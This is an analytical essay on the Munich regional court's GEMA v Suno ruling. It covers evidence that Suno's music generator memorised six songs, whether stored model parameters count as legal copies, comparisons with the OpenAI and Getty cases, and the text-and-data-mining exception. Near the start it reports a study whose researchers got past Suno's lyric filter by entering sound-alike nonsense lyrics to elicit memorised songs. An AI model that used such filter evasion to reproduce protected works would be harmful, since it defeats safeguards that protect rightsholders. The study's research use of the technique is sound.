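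There is also experimental evidence on Suno's own generator, in a study that the chamber cites several times. Roh, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Bob's Confetti*, wanted to know which property of the lyrics leads a generator back to a known song. Suno's filter rejected original English lyrics, so they entered nonsense that sounded like the originals. (The paper's title is their version of "mom's spaghetti", a phrase from an Eminem song.) For comparison, they also entered random words, as well as paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed the sound and the number of syllables. An AI model that can process audio then rated how similar each result was to the original song, from 0 to 1:

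| Lyrics entered | Melody | Rhythm | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Same meaning, different sound | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Same sound, different meaning | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The rhythm scores support part of Suno's argument, because the similarity disappears once the syllables change. The melody scores fall much less. If syllables determined the melody, paraphrases with different syllables should not have produced such similar melodies. However, the comparison used only eight recordings for the paraphrases and six for the random words.

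Roh and colleagues summarise the last row of the table as 91% similarity, but this figure overstates the method's success. Their scores for eleven individual songs average only about 0.76 across melody, rhythm and harmony. The melody scores alone range from 0.43 for Sabrina Carpenter's "Espresso" to 0.93 for Psy's "Gentleman". The results closest to GEMA's test come from two Cantonese songs whose original lyrics got past Suno's filter. Their melodies scored 0.99 and 0.90.

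The study has other weaknesses as evidence. The AI judge processed the singing along with the music, so similar-sounding words may have raised its scores for the music. Roh and colleagues therefore asked human listeners to ignore the words, and they report that these ratings agreed well with the automatic measures. The researchers did not know what Suno had trained on, whereas this was undisputed in the Munich case. Their description of the set-up gives no version number for Suno, so the results may not apply to versions 3.5 and 4. The chamber also read a little too much into the study when it called Suno's model "particularly susceptible", because the main results for sound-alike lyrics come from Suno alone and do not show that other music generators are less susceptible.

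A cleaner test of Suno's explanation would be to give the lyrics of "Forever Young" to a comparable model that had never trained on the song. If that model also produced the tune, the lyrics would explain the match. The chamber had no such experiment and relied instead on musical reasoning, which is convincing for long stretches of matching pitches but less so for rhythm.

*Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), a paper on software that turns lyrics into songs, treats it as established that a song's original lyrics can make YuE, a music generator whose model is openly available, reproduce the song. It adds that researchers have not yet examined in detail the mechanisms that may make this possible.

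Suno came close to conceding the point when it described its model in a submission of 13 February 2026. It explained that training data can contain several variations of a work, and that a model trained on such data forms stronger statistical links between details such as the title or lyrics and musical properties such as the work's key and rhythm. If a user then enters those details, especially rare ones, the learned probabilities lead to outputs with predominantly similar musical properties. Suno regarded these links as learned probabilities, not as a stored song. The chamber cited the passage when explaining how memorisation occurs.

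### Repeating the prompt and choosing the best track

Suno also objected that GEMA had entered the same prompts repeatedly. The chamber replied that repetition does not steer the model. Repetition does give the user more tracks to choose from, however, and GEMA said it had picked the most striking one for each song.

The success rate of the 176 prompts for "Atemlos" is unknown. One prompt succeeded, and GEMA said that the others had also consistently produced infringing tracks. The chamber neither confirmed nor rejected this when it dealt with memorisation.

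Suppose a model that has not memorised a song has a one-in-three chance of guessing each note of its melody by following convention. It would get 20 notes in a row right about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Choosing the best of 352 recordings improves the odds to about one in ten million. A model that has memorised the melody and gives each correct note a 90% chance would get all 20 right in about 12% of attempts. Real melodies are easier to guess than this, because one note often suggests the next, but selection alone is still a poor explanation for a long match.

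Cooper and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to books. They take a passage of 100 tokens, give a language model the first 50, and calculate the probability that it will produce exactly the next 50. If each token has a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of about 0.5%. They count a passage as memorised if that probability is at least 0.1%. To reach this threshold, the model must give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average, which almost never happens unless it has memorised the passage.

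Even one good "Atemlos" track among 352 would be a rate of 0.28%, above that threshold. The comparison is rough, because a recognisable melody is a much looser match than 50 identical tokens, but it shows why a low success rate is compatible with memorisation.

The chamber therefore held that one track per song was enough to show that the song was in the model. Randomness enters only when the software selects a token, so the parameters can contain a song even if the same prompt doesn't always produce it. The number of prompts did count against GEMA elsewhere in the judgment, where GEMA tried to prove that users could call up the songs whenever they chose.

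Lawyers in other AI cases have also disputed which total to compare the number of copies with. Carlini describes a filing that cited his team's work on images as having found only 109 copies or near-copies among 175 million generated pictures. The team had generated 500 pictures for each of 350,000 training images, so the 109 should have been compared with 350,000. Suno's reference to thousands of prompts similarly made the six tracks look rarer than a comparison with the 338 relevant prompts would.

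Paragraph 258 rules out chance as the cause of the reproduction, but it refers to the reproduction of the *lyrics*, which GEMA had supplied in its prompts. The wording may be left over from the chamber's earlier judgment against OpenAI, which concerned lyrics. The chamber evidently meant the music, since the rest of the sentence refers to the length and complexity of the generated music and its extensive similarity to the training data. Suno had not offered chance as an explanation.

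### Was there room for the songs?

Suno argued that its parameters were too small to store even 1% of the training data. The chamber did not check the figure because GEMA had never claimed that the model contained all the training data, and the only relevant question was whether it contained these six songs in recognisable form.

If Suno had trained on 10 million recordings and its model's parameters had room for only 0.1% of them, the model could still store 10,000 recordings, and the six songs would take up 0.06% of that space. Training does not divide the space equally among recordings, which would give each one a thousandth of what it needed, so this limit does not rule out that the model stored the six songs.

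Suno's percentage also refers to the training data, which consisted largely of sound recordings, while GEMA's claim concerned compositions. A four-minute recording takes up almost 4 megabytes as an MP3 file of modest quality. A melody of 400 notes takes up 800 bytes, with one byte for the pitch of each note and another for its length. A neural network does not store melodies in this form, but it can discard most of the data in a recording and still retain the melody.

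Suno then asked why its model would have retained these six songs out of millions. The chamber said GEMA did not have to explain this, but repetition in the training data may be the reason. Carlini reports that language models memorise more of the text that is repeated in their training data, and famous songs are likely to appear on YouTube in many uploads, live versions and covers. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the undisputed facts do not include how many versions of the six songs Suno used.

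Models also memorise books unevenly. In a revised version of the study that the chamber cites, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 openly available language models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it could reproduce nearly the whole text.

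These results undermine Suno's argument from averages, since a model that retains little of its training data can still retain a particular work almost completely. They also mean that finding six famous songs in Suno's model does not show that the rest of GEMA's repertoire is there. Obscure songs are probably less likely to be.

Researchers have less information about music generators. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), few developers measure memorisation, though YuE's did. The tutorial also cites evidence that some audio models memorise more when their training sets are smaller. If the same is true of Suno's model, training on millions of recordings should have reduced memorisation overall, though not necessarily for songs that appeared many times in the training set.

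The chamber compared each track with the song GEMA had named, without a search of all of Suno's training data for other matches. A full search could have shown whether some other song in the data matched just as well, which would have suggested a common formula instead of a memorised song. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* reports an audit that included such a search on another system. For each generated stem (the separate track for one part, such as the bass), the audit searched the whole training set for the closest matches, and listeners then judged them. It found one copy whose rightsholders were missing from the audited system's own attribution record. It did not count copies whose rightsholders the record already named, so this result is not an overall rate of memorisation.

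### Why the chamber refused a technical expert

Suno asked the court to appoint an expert on whether the six songs, or parts of them, were stored or memorised in the model. The court refused, saying that experts give evidence only on facts and that whether breaking a song down into weights and parameters amounts to copying it is a legal question. It also saw no need for an expert to confirm that the model does not work like a large database or that the tracks were not exact copies, because it had not assumed otherwise.

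Suno's remaining argument was the factual claim that outputs cannot prove memorisation. The chamber held that Suno had not engaged sufficiently with the studies GEMA had submitted and had not offered another plausible explanation of how the tracks came about. A report by Suno's own technical expert contained no facts to support such an explanation.

GEMA had proposed two rules of evidence that would have made copying easier to prove. It argued that simple prompts and complex matching music were prima facie proof of copying, and that Suno had to explain the tracks because only Suno could look inside the model. Suno replied that no general experience supported such a presumption and that it had already explained fully how the model works. In its reasons on memorisation, the chamber adopted neither rule by name. It relied on section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, under which judges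 weigh the evidence freely and decide whether it convinces them. However, the chamber held the lack of a plausible alternative explanation against Suno, which came close to what GEMA had asked for.

The chamber's criticism is a little harsh, since Suno had explained that the lyrics narrowed the options and general patterns accounted for the rest. The judges rejected this explanation based on their own understanding of how words and music relate. That understanding is a reasonable basis for saying that lyrics do not determine a melody, but a less secure one for predicting what a particular neural network will do with them.

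An expert with access to the parameters could have tested more directly whether the songs were in the model. Cooper and colleagues could calculate the probability of each passage because the models they studied are openly available. With Suno's transformer, the expert could have calculated the probability it assigned to each successive token of "Forever Young" and compared the result with that for a similar song Suno had not used in training. The chamber mentioned such tests, which measure a model's certainty about its output, as an option when the training data are unknown.

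But Suno had the model and could have run such a test itself. Confidentiality probably would not have prevented this, because the court issued three secrecy orders in February and March 2026. The refusal is therefore easy to defend for the songs whose tracks follow the original melody almost note for note. For "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", where general patterns are a more plausible alternative explanation, a measurement inside the model could have provided evidence that listening to the tracks could not.

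## Why does storage in a model's parameters count as a copy?

After finding that the parameters of Suno's model contained the six songs, the chamber had to decide whether the parameters were legally a copy. Suno argued that they were not, because nobody can listen to a set of numbers. The chamber held that they were (LG München I, paragraphs 262 to 279). This part of the judgment may have the widest consequences, because the reasoning applies to anyone who stores a generative model in Germany, wherever the model was trained.

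Germany's Federal Court of Justice treats any physical fixation of a work as a copy if people can perceive the work through it, directly or indirectly. Readers perceive a printed poem directly, while a song on a CD is perceived indirectly, through a player. GEMA therefore had to show that the songs were physically fixed and that people could perceive them, if necessary with technical help.

The EU Court of Justice has not set out such a compact definition, but Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive covers temporary and permanent copies "by any means and in any form". The chamber read this broadly, in line with the directive's recitals. It pointed out that courts had already accepted versions of works as copies even if they had lost detail or existed only for a moment, including MP3 files, thumbnail pictures and the fragments of a broadcast that pass through a satellite decoder's memory.

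### Fixed in Germany, audible through the generator

Parameters are data, and a server stores data as physical states of its hardware. Suno had stored its model on edge servers in Germany, so the parameters physically existed there. Whether they embodied the songs was a harder question, but the chamber considered it enough that training had enabled the model to generate probable sequences of tokens in which the songs are recognisable. The individual parameters don't need to be protected by copyright, just as the individual letters in a novel aren't.

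The location matters because German copyright law applies only to acts in Germany. Suno trained the model in the United States, so the songs first entered the parameters there. When Suno put the parameters on a German server, it copied them again and, on the chamber's reasoning, copied the songs too. The chamber did not state this step explicitly. It divided the process into three phases (preparing the data, training, and use) and assigned the copy in the model to training, which took place in the United States. But its order prohibits storage in Germany.

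A developer that serves German users only from American data centres would therefore avoid this finding, although it could still infringe by offering its generator in Germany. The finding could also affect people who had no part in the training. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which Cooper and colleagues found had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. If the chamber is right, a company that stores this model on a server in Munich makes a copy of the book and needs permission or an exception, even if nobody there ever uses the model to produce the text.

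Users could hear the six songs only by entering a simple prompt into Suno's generator on a device with a screen. The chamber relied here on *Copydan* (2015), in which the EU court dealt with memory cards in mobile phones and the internal memory of MP3 players. The contents of a memory card also can't be heard without a device.

GEMA's six tracks supported both parts of the definition. They were the evidence that the songs were in the parameters, and they showed that users could make the songs audible. If a higher court decided that the tracks had come from general musical patterns instead, GEMA would lose on both parts.

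### How far do the comparisons with MP3 and JPEG files hold?

Suno's model has discarded much of the recordings' detail, and whatever it retains of a song is spread across its parameters. The chamber answered each point by comparing the model with a familiar file format.

An MP3 file is much smaller than the original recording because the encoding software leaves out sounds that people can barely hear, such as a quiet tone close in pitch to a loud one. The file is still a copy, although most of the original data are gone.

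A progressive JPEG stores a picture in several passes. The first pass describes the whole picture coarsely and later passes add detail, so the information about any one spot is scattered through the file. The chamber took this comparison from a 2023 article by Pesch and Böhme.

Both comparisons answer the objection they are meant for. But a model also differs from these files in several ways:

| | MP3 file | Progressive JPEG | Suno's model |
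|---|---|---|---|
| Typical losses | Barely audible sound | Fine visual detail | Also some notes, chords and instruments |
| Content of the data | One recording | One picture | Patterns from millions of recordings, and at least six songs |
| What the user needs | A player | A viewer | The generator and a suitable prompt |
| Result | The same every time | The same every time | Different from one attempt to the next |

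Unlike an MP3 copy, the generated tracks change some of the tune's notes. This matters little for copyright as long as the composer's creative choices remain recognisable.

All the data in a JPEG file belong to one picture, which software reconstructs by following a published standard. In Suno's model, the same parameters contribute to many possible songs, and nobody can yet identify the ones that hold "Forever Young". Some archive formats are a closer comparison than the chamber's examples, because they compress many files together and store only one copy of a passage that several files share. Such an archive still contains the files, even though they share some of the stored data.

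Other stored works also need an input before anyone can read them. A password-protected document looks like random data until someone enters the password, but the password does not contain the document. Similarly, GEMA's prompts contained no music, so they could not have supplied the melodies. If GEMA had sued Suno over the lyrics, the comparison would have failed, because the prompts contained the lyrics in full.

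Reliability is the most serious difference. An MP3 player turns the same file into the same music every time, whereas GEMA's side obtained 352 recordings from identical prompts for "Atemlos" and submitted one. The chamber needed a separate argument for this, because neither file format produces such varied results. The comparisons also cannot prove that a particular song is in the model. Anyone can check what an MP3 file contains, but the chamber had to infer the contents of Suno's model from the tracks.

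### Are the parameters only statistics?

Suno argued that its parameters express statistical relationships and general musical rules, which copyright does not protect. The chamber replied that the form of a copy is irrelevant, because the directive is meant to keep pace with new technology. This reply is convincing if the statistics are specific enough. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 99% to the correct next note at every step of a melody. Those statistics describe the melody almost as well as sheet music does. In a 2024 article that the chamber cites, Sesing-Wagenpfeil writes of a model predisposed strongly enough towards a certain path to describe the protected structure of a work.

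The chamber did not say how strong this predisposition has to be. Some models continue a tune correctly almost every time, others only by luck, and many fall in between. Computer scientists such as Cooper and colleagues set a numerical threshold for each study, whereas the chamber relied on recognisable outputs. That worked for six famous songs, but it gives developers little guidance on how to test a model before release.

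### The taste of cheese

Suno also submitted a legal opinion that relied on EU court decisions to argue that a copy must be a finished, separate object that people can identify precisely, whatever the context. The chamber traced the requirement to *Levola Hengelo* (2018), in which a cheese maker claimed copyright in the taste of a spreadable cheese. The EU court held that a taste cannot be a work, because people experience tastes subjectively and nobody can identify one with enough precision and objectivity.

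The chamber pointed out that the EU court's case concerned the taste of a cheese spread, and that the court had used this requirement to decide what can be a work, not what counts as copying one. The EU court had named musical works as an example of something people can identify precisely. The chamber added that on Suno's interpretation, a JPEG file would not be a copy either.

The chamber reads *Levola Hengelo* correctly, but this does not fully answer Suno's objection. A company that must stop storing a song needs to know what to delete, and nobody can yet simply remove one song from a model and leave the rest unchanged. The chamber said that the copy in the model was identifiable with sufficient precision, but it did not explain how anyone would identify it except by generating tracks.

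Suno also cited *FAPL/Murphy* (2011), the EU court's decision on satellite decoders, to argue that judges may not infer from a later output that an earlier part of the system contains a copy. That case concerned fragments of a broadcast that exist only briefly, and the EU court held that the fragments present at the same moment must be considered together. The chamber found nothing in the decision about what judges may infer from an output. It added that Suno's parameters, unlike the contents of a decoder's memory, are not constantly overwritten.

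### Does a copy need a player that anyone can use?

Suno argued that nobody could perceive the songs in the parameters, because no "parameter player" exists and an average person could not reconstruct a song from the numbers. The chamber replied that it was sufficient for the songs to be perceptible through the generator. Users have to be able to hear the song or part of it, but they do not have to perceive the individual parameters, just as people who play a CD do not perceive the pits in its surface.

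The chamber went further than the case required, saying that the parameters would be a copy even if only someone with special knowledge and full access to them could retrieve the song. Pesch and Böhme support this position. Sesing-Wagenpfeil likewise argues that difficulty of access may mean a work is not available to the public, but does not rule out a copy. The chamber cites Raue, in a commentary on the German Copyright Act, for the opposite view.

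The disagreement between the chamber and Raue made no difference in Suno's case, because users could hear the songs, but it could be decisive in a case about a model with effective filters. Suno told the court that it had introduced filters that reliably stop users from entering protected lyrics. On the chamber's view, such a filter may prevent infringing tracks, but the copy remains in the model. On Raue's view, a provider might have a better defence, since ordinary users could no longer access the song.

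Scholars also disagree about whether a model contains copies at all. The chamber attributed this disagreement partly to the different facts they assume. A scholar who assumes that training extracts only patterns would conclude that there is no copy.

### Does a copy have to be repeatable?

Suno argued that a copy must be stable and let people retrieve the work as often as they like, and that an increased probability of a certain output was not enough. The chamber answered that the parameters are stable and that someone with full access to them could retrieve the songs repeatedly. In any case, it said, Article 2 does not require repeatability. Section 16(2) of the German Act mentions repeatable playback, but the legislature added those words in 1965 to make clear that records, tapes and films were included, not to narrow the definition.

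The chamber's earlier ruling against OpenAI, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), explains the technical background more clearly. It describes two settings that control how ChatGPT chooses tokens. The "temperature" determines how often the software chooses less probable tokens, and at zero it always chooses the most probable one. The "seed" is the starting value for the random number generator, so the same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers.

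In the usual calculation, the software divides each activation by the temperature before it applies the softmax function. In the earlier example of three tokens with activations of 2, 1 and 0, the temperature has the following effect on the likeliest one:

| Temperature | Probability of the likeliest token | Chance of choosing it ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 67% | 2% |
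| 0.5 | 87% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 83% |

The parameters and the activations they produce are the same in every row. An operator can therefore make a model's outputs much more or less repeatable without changing its parameters. This supports the chamber's view that varying outputs do not rule out a copy in the parameters. The settings of Suno's generator are not among the undisputed facts, and its diffusion model works differently, so the figures only illustrate the principle.

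The chamber had weaker support for its claim that full access would make the songs retrievable repeatedly and independently of context. It cited no test of Suno's parameters that showed this, and it had refused to appoint an expert who could have run one. At a temperature of zero, a transformer would give the same output for the same prompt every time, but someone would still have to enter the prompt, and the output might not be the song.

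### What the chamber took from *GEMA v OpenAI*

Much of the reasoning on copies in the model comes almost word for word from the ruling against OpenAI of 11 November 2025 (42 O 14139/24). GEMA had sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", whose music was at issue in the Suno case. The chamber held that the parameters of two OpenAI models, 4 and 4o, contained the lyrics and were therefore a copy.

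| | OpenAI | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine lyrics | Five compositions and one chorus |
| Prompts | Short questions naming the song | Title, style and complete lyrics |
| What the model had to supply | The words | The music |
| Outputs in evidence | Several for each text | One for each song |

In both cases, the defendant accepted that the works had been in its training data. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT questions such as what the words of a song were. The chatbot answered without searching the internet, so the words had to come from the model.

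OpenAI tried to show that users can provoke almost any output. It gave ChatGPT thirteen small riddles, such as "another way to say 'without breath'", and told it to join the answers into a sentence. The result contained lines from "Atemlos" and from another of the songs, "36 Grad". The chamber replied that GEMA's simple questions were very different from these riddles.

The riddles still show that a chatbot can produce protected lines from clues in the prompt even if its parameters do not contain them. A model that can produce a work is therefore a copy of it only if the content comes from the parameters. GEMA's prompts for Suno were much more detailed than its questions to ChatGPT, but they contained no comparable clues to the melodies.

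LG München I adapted its reasoning from the OpenAI case, which concerned text, to fit music. In the OpenAI case, it defined memorisation as a "complete" adoption of training data in the parameters. That suits text, because a language model's tokens preserve the exact wording. Audio tokens do not preserve every detail, so in the Suno case the chamber added that partial retention is enough. It also dropped the word "completely" from an otherwise almost identical sentence about what had gone into the parameters. The MP3 comparison fits the Suno case better, because in the OpenAI case the chamber had used a music file to explain the copying of words.

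The Suno ruling differs most from the OpenAI ruling on repeatability. In the OpenAI case, the chamber could add that GEMA had met any requirement that a copy be repeatable, because it had submitted further outputs for all nine texts. The chamber could not say this in the Suno case, because GEMA had submitted only one track for each song. If a higher court decides that a copy must be repeatable, the OpenAI ruling could still stand on its facts, but the Suno ruling would be more likely to be overturned.

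OpenAI's appeal is pending before the Higher Regional Court Munich (file number 6 U 3662/25 e), according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' case overview, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, and Förster (2026), an April presentation by the law professor Achim Förster. Förster also notes that some legal scholars agree with the chamber about the copy in the model. An appeal by Suno would go to the same court, so its decision on OpenAI will probably indicate how it would treat Suno's parameters.

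The EU court could settle the question for all member states but has not yet done so. In *Like Company*, an adviser to the court suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its chatbot Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### Why the English High Court found no copy in Stable Diffusion

A week before the OpenAI ruling, on 4 November 2025, the English High Court reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the model was not an "infringing copy", because its parameters did not store Getty's pictures and never had. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article from a branch of the British journalists' union, says the Suno ruling directly contradicts the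 English one. The results do conflict, but the facts of the two cases were very different.

Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because the developer had copied Getty's pictures to make it, not that the model's parameters contained copies of them. The English judge therefore did not have to weigh the kind of evidence GEMA presented in Munich, where generated tracks closely followed particular songs. The near-copy of a photograph that Carlini and his co-authors obtained shows that Stable Diffusion can memorise pictures, but not that it memorised Getty's. Under the Munich test, the model would be a copy of that photograph, but not of every picture in its training data.

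The claims also had different legal bases. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim over the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. This left a claim under the rules on importing and distributing infringing copies made elsewhere. GEMA could rely directly on the reproduction right because Suno had stored the model on German servers.

The English definition of copying covers reproduction in any material form, including electronic storage, so it is not obviously narrower than the German one. The English judge also accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy if it contains or once contained a copy of the work. An English court with proof that a model had memorised a particular picture might therefore reach the same conclusion as the Munich chamber.

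However, the two courts may still disagree about the legal meaning of storage. The Munich chamber considered it enough that a model can generate a recognisable version of a work it has memorised. The English judge regarded the parameters as the product of learned patterns rather than a store of the pictures. Because Getty did not try to prove memorisation, she did not have to decide what would follow if those patterns were specific enough to reproduce a picture.

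Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports. The judges may clarify what counts as an infringing copy under English law. But because Getty did not claim at trial that the model had memorised its pictures, the judges may not need to decide whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it.

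## Why did the text-and-data-mining exception not cover that copy?

Suno argued that even if its model's parameters contained the six songs, the text-and-data-mining exception permitted this. If the court had agreed, Suno could have kept the songs in its model on German servers without paying anyone. LG München I rejected the argument in paragraphs 280 to 310 because the exception does not cover copies in a model and, independently, because Suno had obtained the recordings unlawfully. The first ground matters more to other developers, because it applies even to those who obtained every recording lawfully.

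### The wording of the exception

The text-and-data-mining exception removes a copyright obstacle to automated analysis. A person can count how often the word "heart" occurs in a thousand song lyrics without copying them, but a program has to load each text into memory, which copyright law treats as copying.

Section 44b(1) of the German Copyright Act defines text and data mining as the automated analysis of one or more digital works to obtain information, in particular about patterns, trends and correlations. The definition in Article 2(2) of the DSM Directive is almost the same. Section 44b and Article 4 of the directive permit copying under four conditions:

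- The purpose of the copy is text and data mining.
- The person making the copy has lawful access to the work.
- The rightsholder has not reserved the right to mine the work.
- The person keeps the copy only as long as the mining requires it.

Companies that mine for profit may rely on this exception too, and they owe rightsholders no payment. Research organisations have a separate exception in Article 3, which rightsholders cannot opt out of.

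The chamber ruled that the copy fell outside the scope of the exception because of the purpose it served. It could also have relied on the exception's time limit, since Suno kept its parameters in use long after training had ended. GEMA had argued that the exception can never justify a permanent copy, but the chamber did not address this argument.

### Dividing the process into three phases

The chamber distinguished copies made to analyse works from copies that remain in the model. To do so, it divided the life of a model into three phases, following a 2016 article by the law professor Gerald Spindler and a 2024 ruling of the Regional Court Hamburg.

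| Phase | What happens | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparing the data | The developer extracts the works, converts them into a machine-readable format and builds the training dataset | Yes, in principle, to the copies this requires |
| 2. Training | The software analyses the data and adjusts the parameters | The analysis needs no exception, because it is not a use that copyright restricts. A work that remains in the parameters is a copy, and the exception does not cover it |
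| 3. Use | Users enter prompts and the model generates outputs | This is no longer mining, so the ordinary rules on copying and communication to the public apply |

Spindler's article is older than both the directive and today's music generators, and its scheme does not fit Suno perfectly. The scheme puts adding metadata in the second phase, but Suno attached titles and lyrics to its recordings before training began. The scheme also has no phase for installing the finished model on a server, which is when Suno made the copies in Germany.

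### Can training be data mining at all?

Verfassungsblog (2025) reports that legal scholars disagree about whether the exception applies to generative AI. Opponents can argue that someone who mines newspapers wants to learn about them, whereas the developer of a music generator wants to produce music that competes with existing music. Supporters can reply that the statistical relationships a model learns are patterns and correlations in the legal sense.

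The chamber sided with the supporters. It cited a European Commission paper on artificial intelligence from April 2018 as evidence that EU lawmakers knew about AI training when they passed the directive a year later. Even if they had not known, the chamber said, the directive's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims) call for rules that do not hold back new technology. The EU Court of Justice had interpreted an older exception in a similarly technology-neutral way. The German legislature had also mentioned machine learning when it explained section 44b.

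The Higher Regional Court Hamburg had reached the same conclusion in December 2025, in a photographer's lawsuit against LAION, an organisation that compiles pictures and captions for AI training. LAION had copied the photograph to build a dataset. That copying belongs to the first phase, so the court did not have to decide how the law treats a work that remains in a finished model.

Conventus Law's commentary on the Munich ruling lists format conversion and backups as examples of copies the exception covers. The chamber's own examples in the relevant passage are format conversion and storage in working memory. A backup kept after training is harder to justify, because a developer may keep a copy only while the mining requires it. This distinction did not affect Suno, because its preparatory copies fell under US law.

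### Where analysis ends and copying begins

The chamber starts from the principle that copyright does not protect information about a work. Anyone may note that the chorus of "Atemlos" ends on a minor chord, or count how many Schlager songs do the same. A developer may use software to collect millions of such facts and store them in a model's parameters.

The law permits the preparatory copies because they serve only this analysis. Converting a song's file format does not let anyone enjoy the song, so such a copy does not replace a sale or a stream. According to the chamber, this is also why the law does not entitle authors to payment for such copies.

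The songs in Suno's parameters failed this test because the model had retained their content, which goes beyond extracting information and is therefore not mining. The copies also served no further analysis, so they did not meet the requirement in Article 4(1) that copies be "for the purposes of text and data mining". The chamber considered this wording too clear to be interpreted more favourably to innovation. It noted that the recitals also call for a high level of copyright protection and require permission for uses that no exception covers.

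Sesing-Wagenpfeil had already made the argument about purpose in the 2024 article that the chamber cites on the question of copies in the model. Pesch also emphasises in a commentary on section 44b that the exception is tied to a purpose.

A developer could dispute the claim that the copies serve no further analysis. If a model has memorised "Forever Young" halfway through training, the parameters that hold the song also help to process every later recording, so the copy arguably serves the analysis until training ends.

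This objection would not have helped Suno in Germany, where the finished model generated music for users and did not analyse training data. The chamber did not use this argument, but it makes the result easier to defend. Even if Article 4 covers everything that happens during training, there would need to be a further reason to extend it to a copy that exists to generate music for customers.

### Suno's argument that the exception covers copies at any stage

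Suno argued that section 44b, by its wording, structure and purpose, covers copying mined data at any time, whether during training or in later processes. It relied on the German government's explanation of a 2017 copyright law, which in Suno's view showed that the exception was meant to permit every copy that accompanies mining.

The chamber replied that the 2017 law had introduced an exception for scientific research only, and that under the passage Suno cited, the analysis itself is free but copying protected content requires permission. It also questioned whether the explanation of a national law could show what an EU directive means.

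The last answer is awkward, because fifteen paragraphs earlier the chamber had cited the same page of the same document to show that copyright does not restrict automated analysis. The other two answers are stronger. An explanation of a research exception is weak support for a commercial music service, whatever weight German legislative documents carry.

### Why the chamber did not extend the exception by analogy

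Courts may apply a rule to a situation that its wording does not cover if lawmakers left the gap by mistake and the interests involved are comparable. The chamber was prepared to assume that lawmakers had overlooked memorisation, but it did not consider the interests comparable.

The exception permits preparatory copies because they do not endanger an author's income. A copy in a model does endanger that income, since users can obtain the song from it. If the exception covered that copy, authors would have to tolerate the loss without compensation. The chamber also pointed out that the risk of memorisation comes entirely from the companies that build the models. It followed Sesing-Wagenpfeil in seeing no reason to shift that risk onto the people whose works the models retain.

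For support, the chamber cited recital 17 of the directive, which describes the harm to rightsholders as "minimal". But the recital attributes this to the limited scope of the research exception in Article 3, so it is weaker evidence about commercial mining than the chamber suggests. The recital also concludes that member states should not provide for compensation, and that conclusion does apply to both text-and-data-mining exceptions.

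The chamber also said that applying the exception by analogy would leave authors without protection. This is a little too strong, because they could still reserve their rights under Article 4 and sue over infringing outputs. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, makes both points in defence of the EU's opt-out system. Biga thinks the training stage is not the only place to protect authors, and not necessarily the most effective one.

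The argument about outputs has a practical weakness. GEMA could sue over the six tracks because its own staff had generated them. A composer usually cannot know what strangers generate in private accounts. If the law allowed the copy in the model, the composer would have to find each infringing track separately.

Biga argues more broadly that easier access to data benefits the AI sector and leaves less for rightsholders, and that no set of rules gives both sides the maximum. This is a reasonable way to discuss what the law should be, but the chamber had to decide what Article 4 already permits. Article 4 is about copies made for analysis, so it gives little support to a copy that serves another purpose.

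### Does the AI Act assume that training is unlicensed?

Suno also relied on the EU's AI Act. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including with any reservations of rights under the DSM Directive. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

Suno argued that these duties would make no sense if a provider needed licences for everything in its training data, because it would then have no reason to look for opt-outs. It also claimed that a provider who publishes the summary has done everything copyright law requires.

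The reference to reservations does suggest that lawmakers expected Article 4 to apply to AI training, and the chamber had already accepted that training can fall under the exception. But it does not follow that the exception also covers a song that remains in the finished model.

The chamber rejected the rest of the argument because Article 53 refers to the copyright exception without changing its scope. Recital 108 of the AI Act says the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright rules. According to recital 107, the summary is meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so it would be odd if publishing one took those rights away. The Commission's template has a section for data that providers collected by crawling websites, but listing data there does not make copying it lawful.

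Suno's argument from the EU's code of practice also failed. The code describes measures that providers can use to show that they meet their duties under Article 53, but its copyright chapter states that following the code "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright".

The chamber also noted that Article 53 took effect on 2 August 2025, after the infringements in question. The article applies only to general-purpose models, and the chamber did not discuss whether a model that only makes music is one. It did not need to, since Suno's argument failed even if Article 53 applied.

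### Freedom to conduct a business

Suno argued that the chamber's interpretation would restrict a business model that EU and German law approve of. It cited the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and occupational freedom in Article 12 of the German constitution. It added that generative models have many lawful uses, which the public's freedom of information and artistic freedom protect.

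The chamber replied that neither legal order recognises a business model in which a company may take other people's intellectual property for its own profit without paying. This is wrong as a general statement, because the text-and-data-mining exception lets commercial companies do that for analysis, and the chamber itself had explained why they owe no payment.

Its other reasons are better. Article 17(2) of the Charter expressly protects intellectual property, so Suno's freedom was not the only fundamental right to weigh. An injunction against Suno would not remove music generators from the market, because competitors could still offer models that are licensed or do not infringe. Suno could also avoid the injunction by taking a licence.

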